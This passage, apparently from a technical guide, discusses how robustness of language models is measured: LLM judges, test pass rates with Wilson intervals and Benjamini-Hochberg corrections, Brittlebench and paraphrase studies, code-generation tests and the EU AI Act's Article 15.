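Structured output avoids the problem by having the model fill in a form. In an example for LangTest 2.6.0 on Ecosyste.ms, the form has a yes-or-no field for the answer and others for the reason, a score and a summary. Two outputs count as equal if their answer fields match, so the comparison ignores changes in the reasons. Yes-or-no answers also match easily by chance. A model that chose yes or no with equal probability would agree with itself about half the time, so it would have roughly an even chance of reaching the example's default minimum pass rate of 50%.

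An LLM judge can handle all of these cases, and recent judges often agree closely with people on factual answers. In *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol graded answers from four leading models, including its own, on a three-way scale. Its grades matched those of human annotators for 90% to 93% of the answers, and it ranked the models in the same order. It scored all four models slightly higher than the annotators did, by 0.9 to 2.0 points, with the largest gap for its own answers, though the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

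Other judges are too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions:

| | People: correct | People: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge: correct** | 61.2% | 0.9% |
| **Judge: incorrect** | 10.8% | 27.1% |

The judge and human graders agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In almost all of the disagreements, the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, so GPT-4o's accuracy was 72.0% according to people and 62.1% according to the judge. Some of the answers that the judge wrongly rejected were true but less specific than the official answer.

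Judges are also more likely to reject valid answers that differ from the reference. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), individual judges rejected 25% to 29% of such answers, compared with about 5% of answers that people had marked as simply correct. The judges shared about two thirds of their errors, so adding a second judge would not catch most of the first judge's errors.

This kind of strictness can be mistaken for a lack of robustness. Suppose a model gives 100 valid answers before a rewording and 100 after it, but the number in an unexpected form rises from 10 to 30. A judge that rejects 27% of the answers in an unexpected form and 5% of the others will accept about 93 before the rewording and 88 after. The model's measured accuracy falls by more than four points even though every answer was valid.

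Agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) had three LLM judges and three people score legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. When they scored how comprehensive the reasoning was, agreement was 0.41 among the LLM judges and 0.09 among the people, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Each LLM judge's scores correlated weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. However, the people barely agreed with each other, so their average is a poor standard, and even an excellent judge's scores might have correlated weakly with it.

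How well a judge agrees with humans also depends on which humans it is compared with. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used 1,600 summaries rated by three experts and five crowd workers. One judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' ratings, but at only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowd workers' ratings. The crowd workers' combined ratings were reliable, and the experts predicted them no better than the judge did. The two groups apparently valued different things, so anyone reporting that a judge "agrees with humans" needs to specify which humans.

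### A Twitter sentiment model that fails seven tests

Once each case has passed or failed, someone has to decide whether the pass rate is good enough. Giskard's *Twitter sentiment analysis using RoBERTa model [HuggingFace]* is a notebook (a document that combines code with its results) published in May 2024. It uses the first 500 tweets in the validation part of a public dataset to test a model that labels tweets negative, neutral or positive. Giskard's scan looks for problems, and another command turns those it finds into a test suite. Each of the seven tests requires a pass rate of at least 0.95, and the model failed them all.

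| Edit | Tweets altered | Labels changed | Pass rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uppercase | 500 | 99 | 0.80 | 0.76–0.83 |
| Typos | 481 | 72 | 0.85 | 0.82–0.88 |
| Title case | 500 | 51 | 0.90 | 0.87–0.92 |
| Punctuation removal | 463 | 43 | 0.91 | 0.88–0.93 |
| Lowercase | 492 | 37 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 |
| Switch of religion | 18 | 5 | 0.72 | 0.49–0.88 |
| Switch of country | 37 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.75–0.96 |

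Each pass rate covers only the tweets that the edit changed. Few tweets mention a religion, so the pass rate for the religion test is based on 18 of the 500 tweets.

Giskard's output does not include the intervals in the last column, but they follow from the counts. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true pass rates that fit the data reasonably well. The Wilson interval works better than the usual textbook formula for small samples and for rates near 0 or 1. For a pass rate p on n rows, its limits are

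[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. In the country test, p is 33 ÷ 37 and n is 37, which gives 0.855 ± 0.102, or 0.75 to 0.96.

The country result is compatible with a true pass rate of 0.95, so the test cannot settle whether the model meets the requirement. The same observed pass rate on about 55 tweets would have ruled out 0.95. The religion test has even fewer rows, but its whole interval lies below 0.95, so the model probably falls short there. That interval is wide, however, and the model could be changing anywhere from one label in eight to half of them.

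A small test cannot establish a pass either. Even if no label changes, the test needs at least 73 rows for the whole interval to lie above 0.95, so a perfect score on the 37 country tweets would also have been inconclusive. A report could give one of three verdicts: pass if the whole interval is above the minimum, fail if it is all below, and undecided if the minimum lies inside it.

Whether a model passes depends just as much on the minimum score. LangTest's sample configurations often require 80%. At that level, the Twitter model would have failed only the religion test and narrowly passed the uppercase test with 0.802. The right minimum depends on how much harm a changed label can do. A score of 0.80 might be enough for a company that tracks the general mood of its customers, while 0.95 could be too low for a system that suspends accounts automatically.

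### False alarms from many tests

The model was expected to fail all seven tests, because Giskard built the suite from problems that the scan had just found in the same 500 tweets. Edits that caused no problem did not become tests. For example, the scan's default edits include swapping gendered words, according to Giskard, but the suite contains no such test. A suite made this way is useful for checking a repaired model, but its first run adds no new information about the original one.

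As with slices, running many tests produces some failures by chance. If a model had no real problems and each of 60 independent tests had a 5% chance of a false alarm, a run would produce three false alarms on average, and 95% of runs would produce at least one (1 − 0.95⁶⁰).

The Benjamini-Hochberg correction limits the expected share of false alarms among the problems reported. It works with p-values. For the Twitter model, a p-value is the probability of at least as many changed labels as the test found if the true pass rate were exactly 0.95. To keep the share of false alarms to 5%, the tester does the following:

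1. Sort the tests from the smallest p-value to the largest.
2. Give each test a limit of 0.05 × its rank ÷ the number of tests.
3. Find the last test whose p-value is within its limit, and report that test and every test above it.

| Rank | Test | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Uppercase, typos, title case, punctuation | below 0.0001 | 0.007 to 0.029 |
| 5 | Switch of religion | 0.0015 | 0.036 |
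| 6 | Lowercase | 0.010 | 0.043 |
| 7 | Switch of country | 0.11 | 0.050 |

Six failures remain, and the country test no longer counts as one. The older Bonferroni correction is stricter because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. It gives every test the same threshold, 0.05 ÷ 7 = 0.007, so the lowercase test would no longer count as a failure either.

The number of tests used in the correction should include those that found nothing, so they are worth reporting. Counting the missing gender test as an eighth would not change the outcome here, but leaving out 50 tests that found nothing could. The experimental setting in Giskard's slice search applies the same correction, but only for some accuracy measures.

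### Separating an edit's effect from the model's randomness

A classifier normally gives the same label every time it receives the same text, and Giskard's scan includes a check that it does. A language model may not, so some of the changes after an edit are due to chance. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a paper from the ICML conference, devised a test that separates the two causes:

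1. Collect k answers to the original prompt and k answers to the edited one.
2. Turn the answers into vectors and measure the similarity of every pair of original answers. Then do the same for every pair made up of one original answer and one answer to the edited prompt. With k = 20, this gives 190 similarities of the first kind and 400 of the second.
3. Measure how much the two collections of similarities differ. Rauba and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero if the collections have the same distribution and grows as they move apart. This is the effect size.
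4. Mix all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and repeat steps 2 and 3 on these groups. Do this B times.

If the edit had no effect, the real grouping is no different from a random one, and its divergence should not stand out. The p-value is

(1 + number of random splits with a divergence at least as large as the real one) ÷ (1 + B)

If 14 of 999 random splits match or exceed the real divergence, the p-value is 15 ÷ 1,000, or 0.015. The random splits need no further calls to the model, which are usually the main expense. But k cannot be too small. With three answers to each prompt, there are only 20 ways to split the six answers, so even the clearest effect cannot get a p-value much below 0.05.

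Rauba and colleagues tried this on a healthcare question by adding an instruction to act in a certain role. They expected four medical roles, such as a doctor or nurse, to leave the answers much the same, and four others, such as a comedian or a child, to change them. For five of the nine models, the table shows how many roles in each group had a significant effect.

| Model | Medical roles (of 4) | Other roles (of 4) |
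|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 3 |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3 | 0 |

The paper concludes that smaller models are less robust. Gemma's results fit this, but the small Llama model did as well as GPT-3.5. Of the experiment's 72 tests, 18 were significant at the 5% level, compared with the three or four expected by chance. The paper recommends the Bonferroni correction for large sets of edits. Applied to all 72 tests, the correction would leave at most two significant results, both for the comedian.

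The effect sizes are hard to interpret without the p-values. The "medical practitioner" role's effect size of 0.25 on GPT-4 was not significant, but the robot role's 0.26 on GPT-3.5 was. Two small samples differ somewhat even when nothing has changed, so the divergence is rarely near zero. The results also varied with the model used to make the vectors, and long prompts made changes harder to detect.

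A significant result means that the answers changed, but a change can be harmless or even correct. To allow for this, Rauba and colleagues also asked models for advice on patients' heart disease and made two kinds of edit. The first kind, such as a new name for the patient, should not affect the advice, while the second, such as a cholesterol level that put the patient in a different risk group, should. A good model rarely changes its advice after the first kind of edit and often does after the second. Phi-3 was the best choice if the user's limit on needless changes was 1%, and Mistral 7B was the best if it was 5%.

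The same method can compare two models on one prompt. Other studies divide the variation in a model's scores among several causes.

### What the reports show

From LangTest's summary table, a reader can see at once which requirements the model missed, and the counts are enough to calculate an interval.

Giskard's scan reports are organized around possible problems. Giskard runs a bot that scans public models and posts the results on Hugging Face as a message to the developers. giskard-bot's *Report for textattack/bert-base-uncased-SST-2* covers a BERT model that classifies sentences from film reviews. It lists nine possible problems, each with a severity label and three examples. Typos changed 100 of 800 predictions, a fail rate of 12.5%, which the bot labels "major". The other eight are slices of the data on which the model had low precision or recall.

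The examples are the most useful part because they let a reader check the verdict. One typo case changes "holden caulfield did it better" to "holdsn caulfkeld did t better", and the prediction changes from positive to negative. The post later lists the original sentence among the model's errors on unedited text, because its correct label is negative. The typos therefore changed a wrong prediction to the right one, and the test counted this as a failure.

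The examples also suggest that the post counts some problems twice. One slice contains sentences with an average word length between about 4.5 and 4.6 letters, and another contains sentences in which spaces make up about 18% of the characters. Both have a precision of 0.788 and the same three examples, because a text with longer words has fewer spaces. A second pair overlaps in the same way, so the eight slices probably amount to six problems.

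The post doesn't give the number of sentences in each slice, so a reader cannot calculate an interval for its figures. It doesn't explain its severity labels, though every problem labelled "major" has a figure above 10% and every "medium" problem has one below 10%. It also leaves out the edits that caused no problems, which LangTest's table would include as passes.

giskard-bot warns that automated scans can raise false alarms and miss real problems, and asks the developers to review the findings. A public post can also alert people who use the model, provided they find it. This one is in the discussion area of an application on Hugging Face and not on the model's own page, so someone about to download the model could easily miss it.

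### What a reader needs to repeat a result

The results in Giskard's notebook are better documented than many. The notebook gives the model's name, the dataset, the exact rows, the code and the log, but not the package versions. Its first command installs the latest versions, so running it today would probably install Giskard 3, which does not have the scan.

To repeat a robustness result, a reader needs:

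- the exact version of the model, with the prompt and settings such as the temperature, which controls how random the output is
- the saved test suite, or else the source data, the tool's version, the settings of every edit and the random seed
- the rule for comparing outputs, including any similarity threshold, or the judge's name, version and instructions
- the definition of each score, with the number of cases it covers
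- the number of times each case ran
- a list of all the tests, including those that found nothing
- the output for every row, so that the reader can calculate other scores and look for unfair cases

The saved suite and outputs matter most for language models available only through a company's paid service. If the company withdraws a model, nobody can run the test on it again, but a reader can still check the scores against the saved outputs.

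### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Robustness reports may soon have a legal use in the European Union, where the AI Act sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 15 requires these systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). They must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people. Where appropriate, developers must also protect them against adversarial examples.

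The article requires developers to state a system's accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use, but it has no such requirement for robustness. It sets no minimum pass rate and specifies no test, though the Commission is to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal difficulties and shortcomings in these provisions.

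As of December 2026, Article 15 does not yet apply, because an amendment passed this year delayed the rules for high-risk systems. According to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*, those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into products.

Technical standards are meant to supply the missing detail, and the law presumes that a system that follows the official standards meets the corresponding requirements. The European standards bodies missed deadlines for them in April and August 2025. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as finished and the rest as in development.

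*Article 15*, a guide from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists robustness test reports among the ways to demonstrate compliance. The item is a yes-or-no question about whether the developer has completed and recorded tests under difficult or imperfect conditions, so a developer whose model failed every test could still answer yes.

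## How much noisy and reworded prompts change language models' answers

The layout of a prompt can affect a language model's score as much as the question does. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2024) varied only the separators, capital letters and spacing of a prompt, so one version might use "Question:" and "Answer:" and another "QUESTION -" and "ANSWER -". *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these choices moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Rewording also had a large effect, and *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a gap of 45 points between the best and worst prompts for Llama 2 70B, which scored only 9% on the worst.

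Those figures are maximums, and the models date from 2023 or earlier. Three studies from 2026 tested newer models, and their results seem to conflict on how much of the problem remains.

### Accuracy losses in Brittlebench

Brittlebench, from Meta, applies 15 edits to eight existing benchmarks. Six are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC, GPQA, TruthfulQA, MathQA and LogiQA. In the other two, the model writes out its answer. GSM8K has maths word problems, and HumanEval asks for short programs. The edits fall into four groups:

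- **Word-level edits:** typos, missing small words such as "of", extra spaces, and words split in two or run together
- **Padding:** five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the text
- **Added context:** a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase
- **Paraphrases:** rewrites by GPT-4o that change the vocabulary, the grammar or both

The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy were lost on the multiple-choice benchmarks in Romanou and colleagues' tests. Each figure is for the most damaging edit in its group, averaged over the six benchmarks.

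| Model | Word-level | Padding | Added context | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

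Word-level edits hurt every model, including the largest, by a similar amount. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and raised the average scores of the two Llama 3.1 models by about two to three points. One possible reason is that GPT-4o cleans up a question's wording when paraphrasing it.

The table reports the worst edit in each group, so a typical edit did less damage. Claude lost 6.5 points to extra spaces, 4.3 to typos, 1.9 to split words and 0.2 to spaces around punctuation. The typos were also much more frequent than in ordinary writing. By default, Brittlebench gives each word a 50% chance of being altered, while MulTypo's main comparisons used a rate of 10%.

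Quotation marks reduced Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.9%, which is about what guessing would achieve. This result is the basis for the paper's headline figure, a drop of "up to ~21%". An earlier version of the paper gave a smaller maximum. When the prompt also included worked examples, quotation marks reduced accuracy from 33.1% to 10.7%. That is well below guessing, so many of the model's outputs probably contained no answer that the harness could read.

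GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and answered 74.0% of the unedited questions correctly, compared with 81.5% for Qwen3 32B, so its results do not show the model at its best. Ten of the 15 edits each lowered its accuracy by 3.5 to 5.7 points, even edits as slight as spaces around punctuation. The losses varied greatly between benchmarks. The 95% interval for GPT-5's loss is 0.7 to 12.4 points under paraphrasing and 4.1 to 17.2 points under word-level edits. Claude's interval for word-level edits, 4.2 to 10.1 points, overlaps with GPT-5's, so the study does not establish which model is less affected by noise.

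Some of the loss may come from unfair test cases, although Romanou and colleagues' LLM judge accepted 99.8% of the cases it checked. Three people labelled a smaller sample, and their labels matched the judge's in 94% of cases. Since the judge rejected almost no cases, most of the disagreements must be cases that it accepted and people rejected. If 5% of the edited questions really were unanswerable, a model that normally scores 80% would lose almost three points by guessing among four options on those questions (5% × (80 − 25)), compared with Claude's total loss of 4.3 points from typos.

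### Rankings, paired edits and step-by-step reasoning

The edits lowered some models' accuracy more than others', which matters to someone choosing between models. Romanou and colleagues ranked the six open models on each benchmark before and after every edit, and a single edit changed the ranking in 63% of cases. For example, quotation marks cut the average score of Qwen3 8B from 78.5% to 62.0% but that of Qwen3 4B only from 75.7% to 68.5%, so the smaller model scored higher.

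Many of the other changes in ranking were small. Adding spaces around punctuation gave an average rank correlation of 0.91, close to the 0.94 that results from swapping two neighbours in a list of six. The averages for edits to quotation marks and line breaks were 0.67 and 0.63, which means larger reorderings. The 63% figure counts small and large reorderings equally. Including worked examples in the prompt made the rankings more stable, but even the mildest edits still changed them on about half of the benchmarks.

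Rewording can also change how models rank on other kinds of test. *MemToC* (2026) examines what models do when a tool's output conflicts with their memorized knowledge. Across three wordings of the same questions, each model's rate of keeping its original answer varied by 7 to 15 percentage points. Qwen2.5 7B had the highest rate of the models under one wording and the lowest under another.

Real users often make several kinds of mistake at once. In a case study on Qwen3 8B and MMLU, Romanou and colleagues applied edits in pairs. Some pairs lowered accuracy by about 45 points, far more than either edit alone. The two edits seldom cancelled each other out, and their order could change how much accuracy fell.

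Asking a model to reason step by step may help it work out what a garbled question means. Romanou and colleagues tried this with Claude Opus 4.5 on questions with typos, missing small words and extra spaces. Reasoning raised the model's accuracy from 92.0% to 93.0% on unedited questions and from 89.2% to 90.6% on edited ones, so the loss from the edits shrank from 2.8 points to 2.4.

Both losses are smaller than the 4.3 to 6.5 points Claude lost with the same three edits in the main results, where its accuracy on unedited questions was 78.6%. The reasoning experiment excluded questions for which the program could not extract an answer. This exclusion may explain part of the difference, which again suggests that noise causes some failures of format as well as understanding.

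Another model rated the quality of Claude's reasoning, and the edits lowered the ratings by two to three points out of 100. Higher-rated reasoning also tended to reach the right answer, but this is weak evidence because the rater saw the correct answer and could have favored reasoning that reached it.

### Splitting the variation between questions and prompts

An accuracy drop does not reveal whether a model fails on the same questions every time or on different ones after each edit. To separate these cases, Romanou and colleagues divide up the variance of the results. Let Y be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, D the question and P the version of the prompt. Then

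Var(Y) = Var over D of (average of Y over P) + average over D of (variance of Y over P)

The first term is large when some questions are consistently easy for the model and others consistently hard, and the second is large when the model gets the same question right in some versions and wrong in others.

Take two questions, each asked in four versions. The model gets the first question right four times and the second twice.

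| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Question B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Six of the eight answers are right, so the total variance is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875. The questions' averages, 1 and 0.5, each lie 0.25 from the overall average of 0.75, so the variance between questions is 0.25² = 0.0625. The variances within the two questions are 0 and 0.25, which average 0.125. The brittleness score is the within-question share of the total variance, 0.125 ÷ 0.1875, or two thirds.

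This share was about half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for Claude and GPT-5. Size made little difference among the open models.

A model can have a high brittleness score even if it rarely fails. Suppose a model answers ten questions in four versions each and makes one mistake in the 40 answers. The variance within questions is 0.01875 and the total variance is 0.0244, so its brittleness score is 77%, higher than in the example above, although 97.5% of its answers are right. Because the score describes the kind of errors that remain, it should be reported with accuracy. It also depends on the choice of edits, because harsher edits would raise it for every model.

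The model's randomness also inflates the share. In the example, the wording of versions 2 and 4 may cause the model to get question B wrong. Or the model may have an even chance of getting it right in any version. Asking each version ten times would distinguish these cases. If the wording is the cause, the model would nearly always get versions 1 and 3 right and versions 2 and 4 wrong. If chance is the cause, it would get every version right about half the time.

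The full formula has a third term for this, the average variance over repeated runs of the same prompt. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they could not estimate this term, and the share of variance they attribute to the prompts includes any randomness. They therefore treat that share as an upper limit. They set Claude's temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness.

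### Does robustness come with competence?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* that models become robust on a task as they master it. When a model changes its answers after a hard question is reworded, they attribute this to the model being bad at the question, and they expect the instability to disappear as models improve. They conclude that researchers may need to put less effort into measuring robustness separately.

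The study tested nine open models on 100 examples from each of six datasets, ranging from the sentiment of film reviews to graduate-level science. Each model answered each example in 24 settings, covering every combination of two paraphrases, two or four worked examples, three noise conditions (none, a different character in place of spaces, or random strings at both ends) and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on an example only if all 24 answers were the same.

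Across the models and datasets, accuracy explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, accuracy was 95% to 97% and robustness was 81% to 94%. Robustness was this high because the models' errors were concentrated on a few reviews, and they answered the others correctly in all 24 settings. A model with 97% accuracy that made its mistakes at random would get all 24 settings right on only 48% of the reviews (0.97²⁴).

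An independent benchmark of questions about tables had a similar pattern, with a dataset-level correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness. On its dataset of financial reports, however, Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of 14 models, 4%, and the highest robustness score, 63%. The benchmark counts a model as robust if its score on a question stays the same, so a model that always fails gets a perfect robustness score.

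The main correlation between accuracy and robustness arises partly because Ashury-Tahan and colleagues calculated both over the same 24 settings, so errors caused by the noise would lower both. Much of the correlation also reflects differences between easy and hard datasets, and models with similar accuracy on the same dataset can still differ widely in robustness. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b were within a point of each other in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of the examples and the smaller on 56%. Each figure is rough because it is based on only 100 examples, but a 22-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

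The argument does help explain one of Brittlebench's results, that prompts accounted for more than half of the variance on MMLU and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues attribute this to saturation, because once models know most of the answers, noise causes many of the remaining errors. That is plausible for MMLU, but the nine models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested averaged only 45% on GPQA. A model that has to guess will change its answer after almost any edit, so lack of competence is a more likely explanation for the GPQA result.

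### Stable averages and unstable answers

Faghih and colleagues used only paraphrases and had models write their answers instead of choosing from a list. They tested 13 models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families on factual questions from SimpleQA and TruthfulQA and maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, some neutral and some in a particular tone, such as formal or casual. They kept a paraphrase only if it shared less than 80% of its words with the original, an LLM judge accepted it as the same question, and a second model found that each version implied the other. They ran all models with settings that remove random variation.

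Average accuracy usually changed by less than five percentage points. The table gives the results for GPT-4.1, in per cent. The last column is the share of questions whose grade (right, wrong or not attempted) on the original wording differed from the most common grade across the paraphrases.

| Dataset | Right on the original | Average over wordings | Right on every wording | Different grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
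| SimpleQA | 38.3 | 37.4 | 25.0 | 13.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3 | 73.7 | 58.5 | 9.1 |
| GSM8K | 94.0 | 89.7 | 70.0 | 3.1 |
| MATH-500 | 94.4 | 90.5 | 84.6 | 4.9 |

The average score on SimpleQA barely changed, but for a third of the questions GPT-4.1 had answered correctly, it got at least one other wording wrong. Gains on some questions offset losses on others. The clearest example is the small model Qwen3 1.7B on TruthfulQA. It scored 16.9% both on the original questions and when each question received its most common grade across paraphrases, but the two grades differed on 23.1% of the questions. Not all of these differences involve a correct answer, since a change from a wrong answer to "I don't know" also counts.

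The GSM8K result probably exaggerates the instability. Faghih and colleagues had people compare paraphrases with the originals, and these reviewers confirmed that 92.4% of those for GSM8K kept the same meaning. Each question had about eight paraphrases, so if the faulty ones were spread evenly, about half of the questions would have at least one with a slightly different meaning (1 − 0.924⁸·⁴ = 49%). A model that answered the faulty paraphrase correctly would fail the question. GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and Qwen3 32B also had suspiciously similar scores, with all three getting between 68% and 70% of questions right on every wording, as they would if the same faulty paraphrases had counted against all three.

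Results with a stricter filter support this suspicion. When GPT-5 also had to approve every paraphrase, the share confirmed by people rose to about 97.7%. The rate of different grades fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1 mini, but only from 13.7% to 13.1% for Llama 3 8B. The weaker model's failures were therefore mostly real, while a third to a half of the strong models' failures disappeared with the doubtful paraphrases.

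Reasoning helped more here than in Brittlebench, but only on some tasks. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3 32B got 93.6% of the MATH-500 problems right in every wording, up from 76.7%. On GSM8K the figure rose only from 67.9% to 71.1%. On SimpleQA, which tests whether a model remembers facts, the rate at which different wordings got different grades rose from 15.0% to 20.5%.

Faghih and colleagues also had models paraphrase each question before answering it. On SimpleQA, this raised the share of right answers for six of seven models, but mainly because the models attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%. Another remedy is to combine the answers to several prompts, but *The Wording Effect* (2026) reports that this takes 5 to 40 times as much computation as a single answer.

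### How far the three studies conflict

The studies seem to disagree mostly because they measure different things. Brittlebench's main table reports the accuracy lost under the worst of several edits. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues measure whether all the answers to a question agree, and Faghih and colleagues compare changes in answers with the change in average accuracy. Gains on some questions can offset losses on others in an average, so a small loss in one study is compatible with many changed answers in another.

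The paraphrase results also support the link with competence. GPT-4.1's grade changed on 13.9% of questions in SimpleQA, its hardest dataset, and on less than 5% in the two maths sets, where it was right about 94% of the time. As in the benchmark of table questions, the link does not hold when performance is very poor. Qwen2.5 7B answered only 0.4% of SimpleQA correctly, but its grade changed on just 1.8% of the questions because it declined to answer nearly all of them.

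Studies disagree on whether the type of edit matters. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that changing the noise, the paraphrase or the temperature had very little effect on average accuracy, and they treat all such edits as interchangeable noise. In Brittlebench, however, adding spaces at both ends of the text left Qwen3 8B's accuracy unchanged, while adding quotation marks lowered it by 16.5 points. The 24 settings that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested also included no typos or missing words, the two edits that lowered GPT-5's accuracy most and that lowered Claude's more than any other edit except extra spaces. Their finding may therefore apply only to the mild edits they tested.

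The other is over whether accuracy can stand in for a robustness test. Accuracy is a good guide to which tasks a model will handle consistently, but not to which of two similar models to choose. Qwen3 8B was more accurate than Qwen3 4B on clean questions but much less robust to quotation marks. On film reviews, where all nine models were 95% to 97% accurate, the share of reviews that got more than one answer over the 24 settings ranged from 6% to 19%, depending on the model. A company that classifies a million reviews would want to know where its model falls in that range, and it could not learn this from the accuracy figures.

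### Programs and worked answers

Models can make mistakes more easily when writing a program than when answering a multiple-choice question, because one wrong character can stop the program from running. In HumanEval, the model receives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do, then writes the rest. Word-level edits to the prompt reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%.

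The models often copied errors from the edited prompts into their programs. After an edit that split words, one wrote `return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)`, which has the right logic but cannot run. Copying these errors is a weakness if the model is meant to repair its users' typos. But such edits are an unfair test of understanding, because the prompt is partly code, and splitting a name in code changes what the code means. Romanou and colleagues checked whether edits preserved the needed information only for the six multiple-choice benchmarks, not for these programming prompts.

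Padding and adding context left the original words of the prompts intact, so their results are easier to interpret. Padding lowered the HumanEval scores by 6.5 and 10.8 points, and adding context lowered them by 19.5 points for Qwen and 7.4 for Llama.

On GSM8K, padding lowered Qwen3 32B's score from 65.1% to 20.5%. Llama 3.3 70B lost only 4.5 points with padding, and gained 11.8 when context was added to the prompt. Qwen's 65.1% baseline is suspect because Faghih and colleagues measured 94.2% for the same model on almost a thousand GSM8K problems. Brittlebench's harness probably rejected many correct solutions because of how the model presented them, and padding may have increased the number rejected. If so, the 45-point drop is weak evidence that padding harmed the model's arithmetic.

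Rabbi, Ding and Yang (2025), in *A Multi-Language Perspective on the Robustness of LLM Code Generation*, take more care to keep the code intact. They extend an existing test for Python to Java, C++ and JavaScript, with 28 edits to the description, function name, syntax and layout. Before they add typos to a description, a program finds the names and types that also appear in the code and protects them. Their syntax edits preserve what the code does, for example by turning one kind of loop into another, rewriting "a < b" as "b > a", or inserting a block that never runs.

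Each edit produces five versions of a prompt, and under the strictest score a model must solve all five. In one example, the model CodeGen wrote a correct function called `greatestCommonDivisor`. When a typo changed the name to `grewtestCommonDivisor`, CodeGen used a different method that gave wrong results, even though the text above the function still described what it should compute.

With too few checks on each program, a prompt edit that led the model to write a subtly wrong program would appear harmless. Rabbi and colleagues started from the benchmark HumanEval-X, which has about seven checks per problem, and a faulty program can pass them by luck. A Java function that was supposed to return the distinct elements of a list in order passed the original checks but failed on a list of negative numbers. They increased the average to more than 700 checks per problem.

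Some of the edits to descriptions are poor. One type inserts synonyms without regard to context and produced "Filter an input stimulation list of strings", which could mislead a human programmer too. The four models tested, two versions each of InCoder and CodeGen, date from 2022, so the method is now more interesting than their scores.

### Newer models

The models in all these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. If robustness does increase with competence, current models should do better on the same benchmarks, but the old scores don't show how much better. Humanity's First Exam tested leading models of late 2026, but its variants can change the correct answer as well as the wording, so its scores don't measure sensitivity to wording alone.

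*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) isolates the effect of wording more cleanly, though it measures a choice instead of accuracy. Each prompt describes a living being and an object affected by the same event and asks which the model would deal with first. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 of these prompts, with instructions to keep every physical detail and the order of the options, and 262 rewrites passed two judges. The researchers also read 50 rewrites and found no change of meaning. The rewording caused no statistically reliable shift in how often four models put the living being first. Because this result compares averages, individual answers may still have changed in both directions.

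## Comparing two versions on the same test cases

A new version of a model can score higher on average and still fail on inputs that the old version handled. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives an example from the update of Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. In one problem, Judy teaches five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, and each class has 15 students who pay $15 each. Qwen 2.5 correctly calculated that she earns $7,425 a week. Qwen 3 answered $2,925, the income from 13 classes, as if the week had only one weekday. Yet Qwen 3 was about four percentage points more accurate across the study's tasks.

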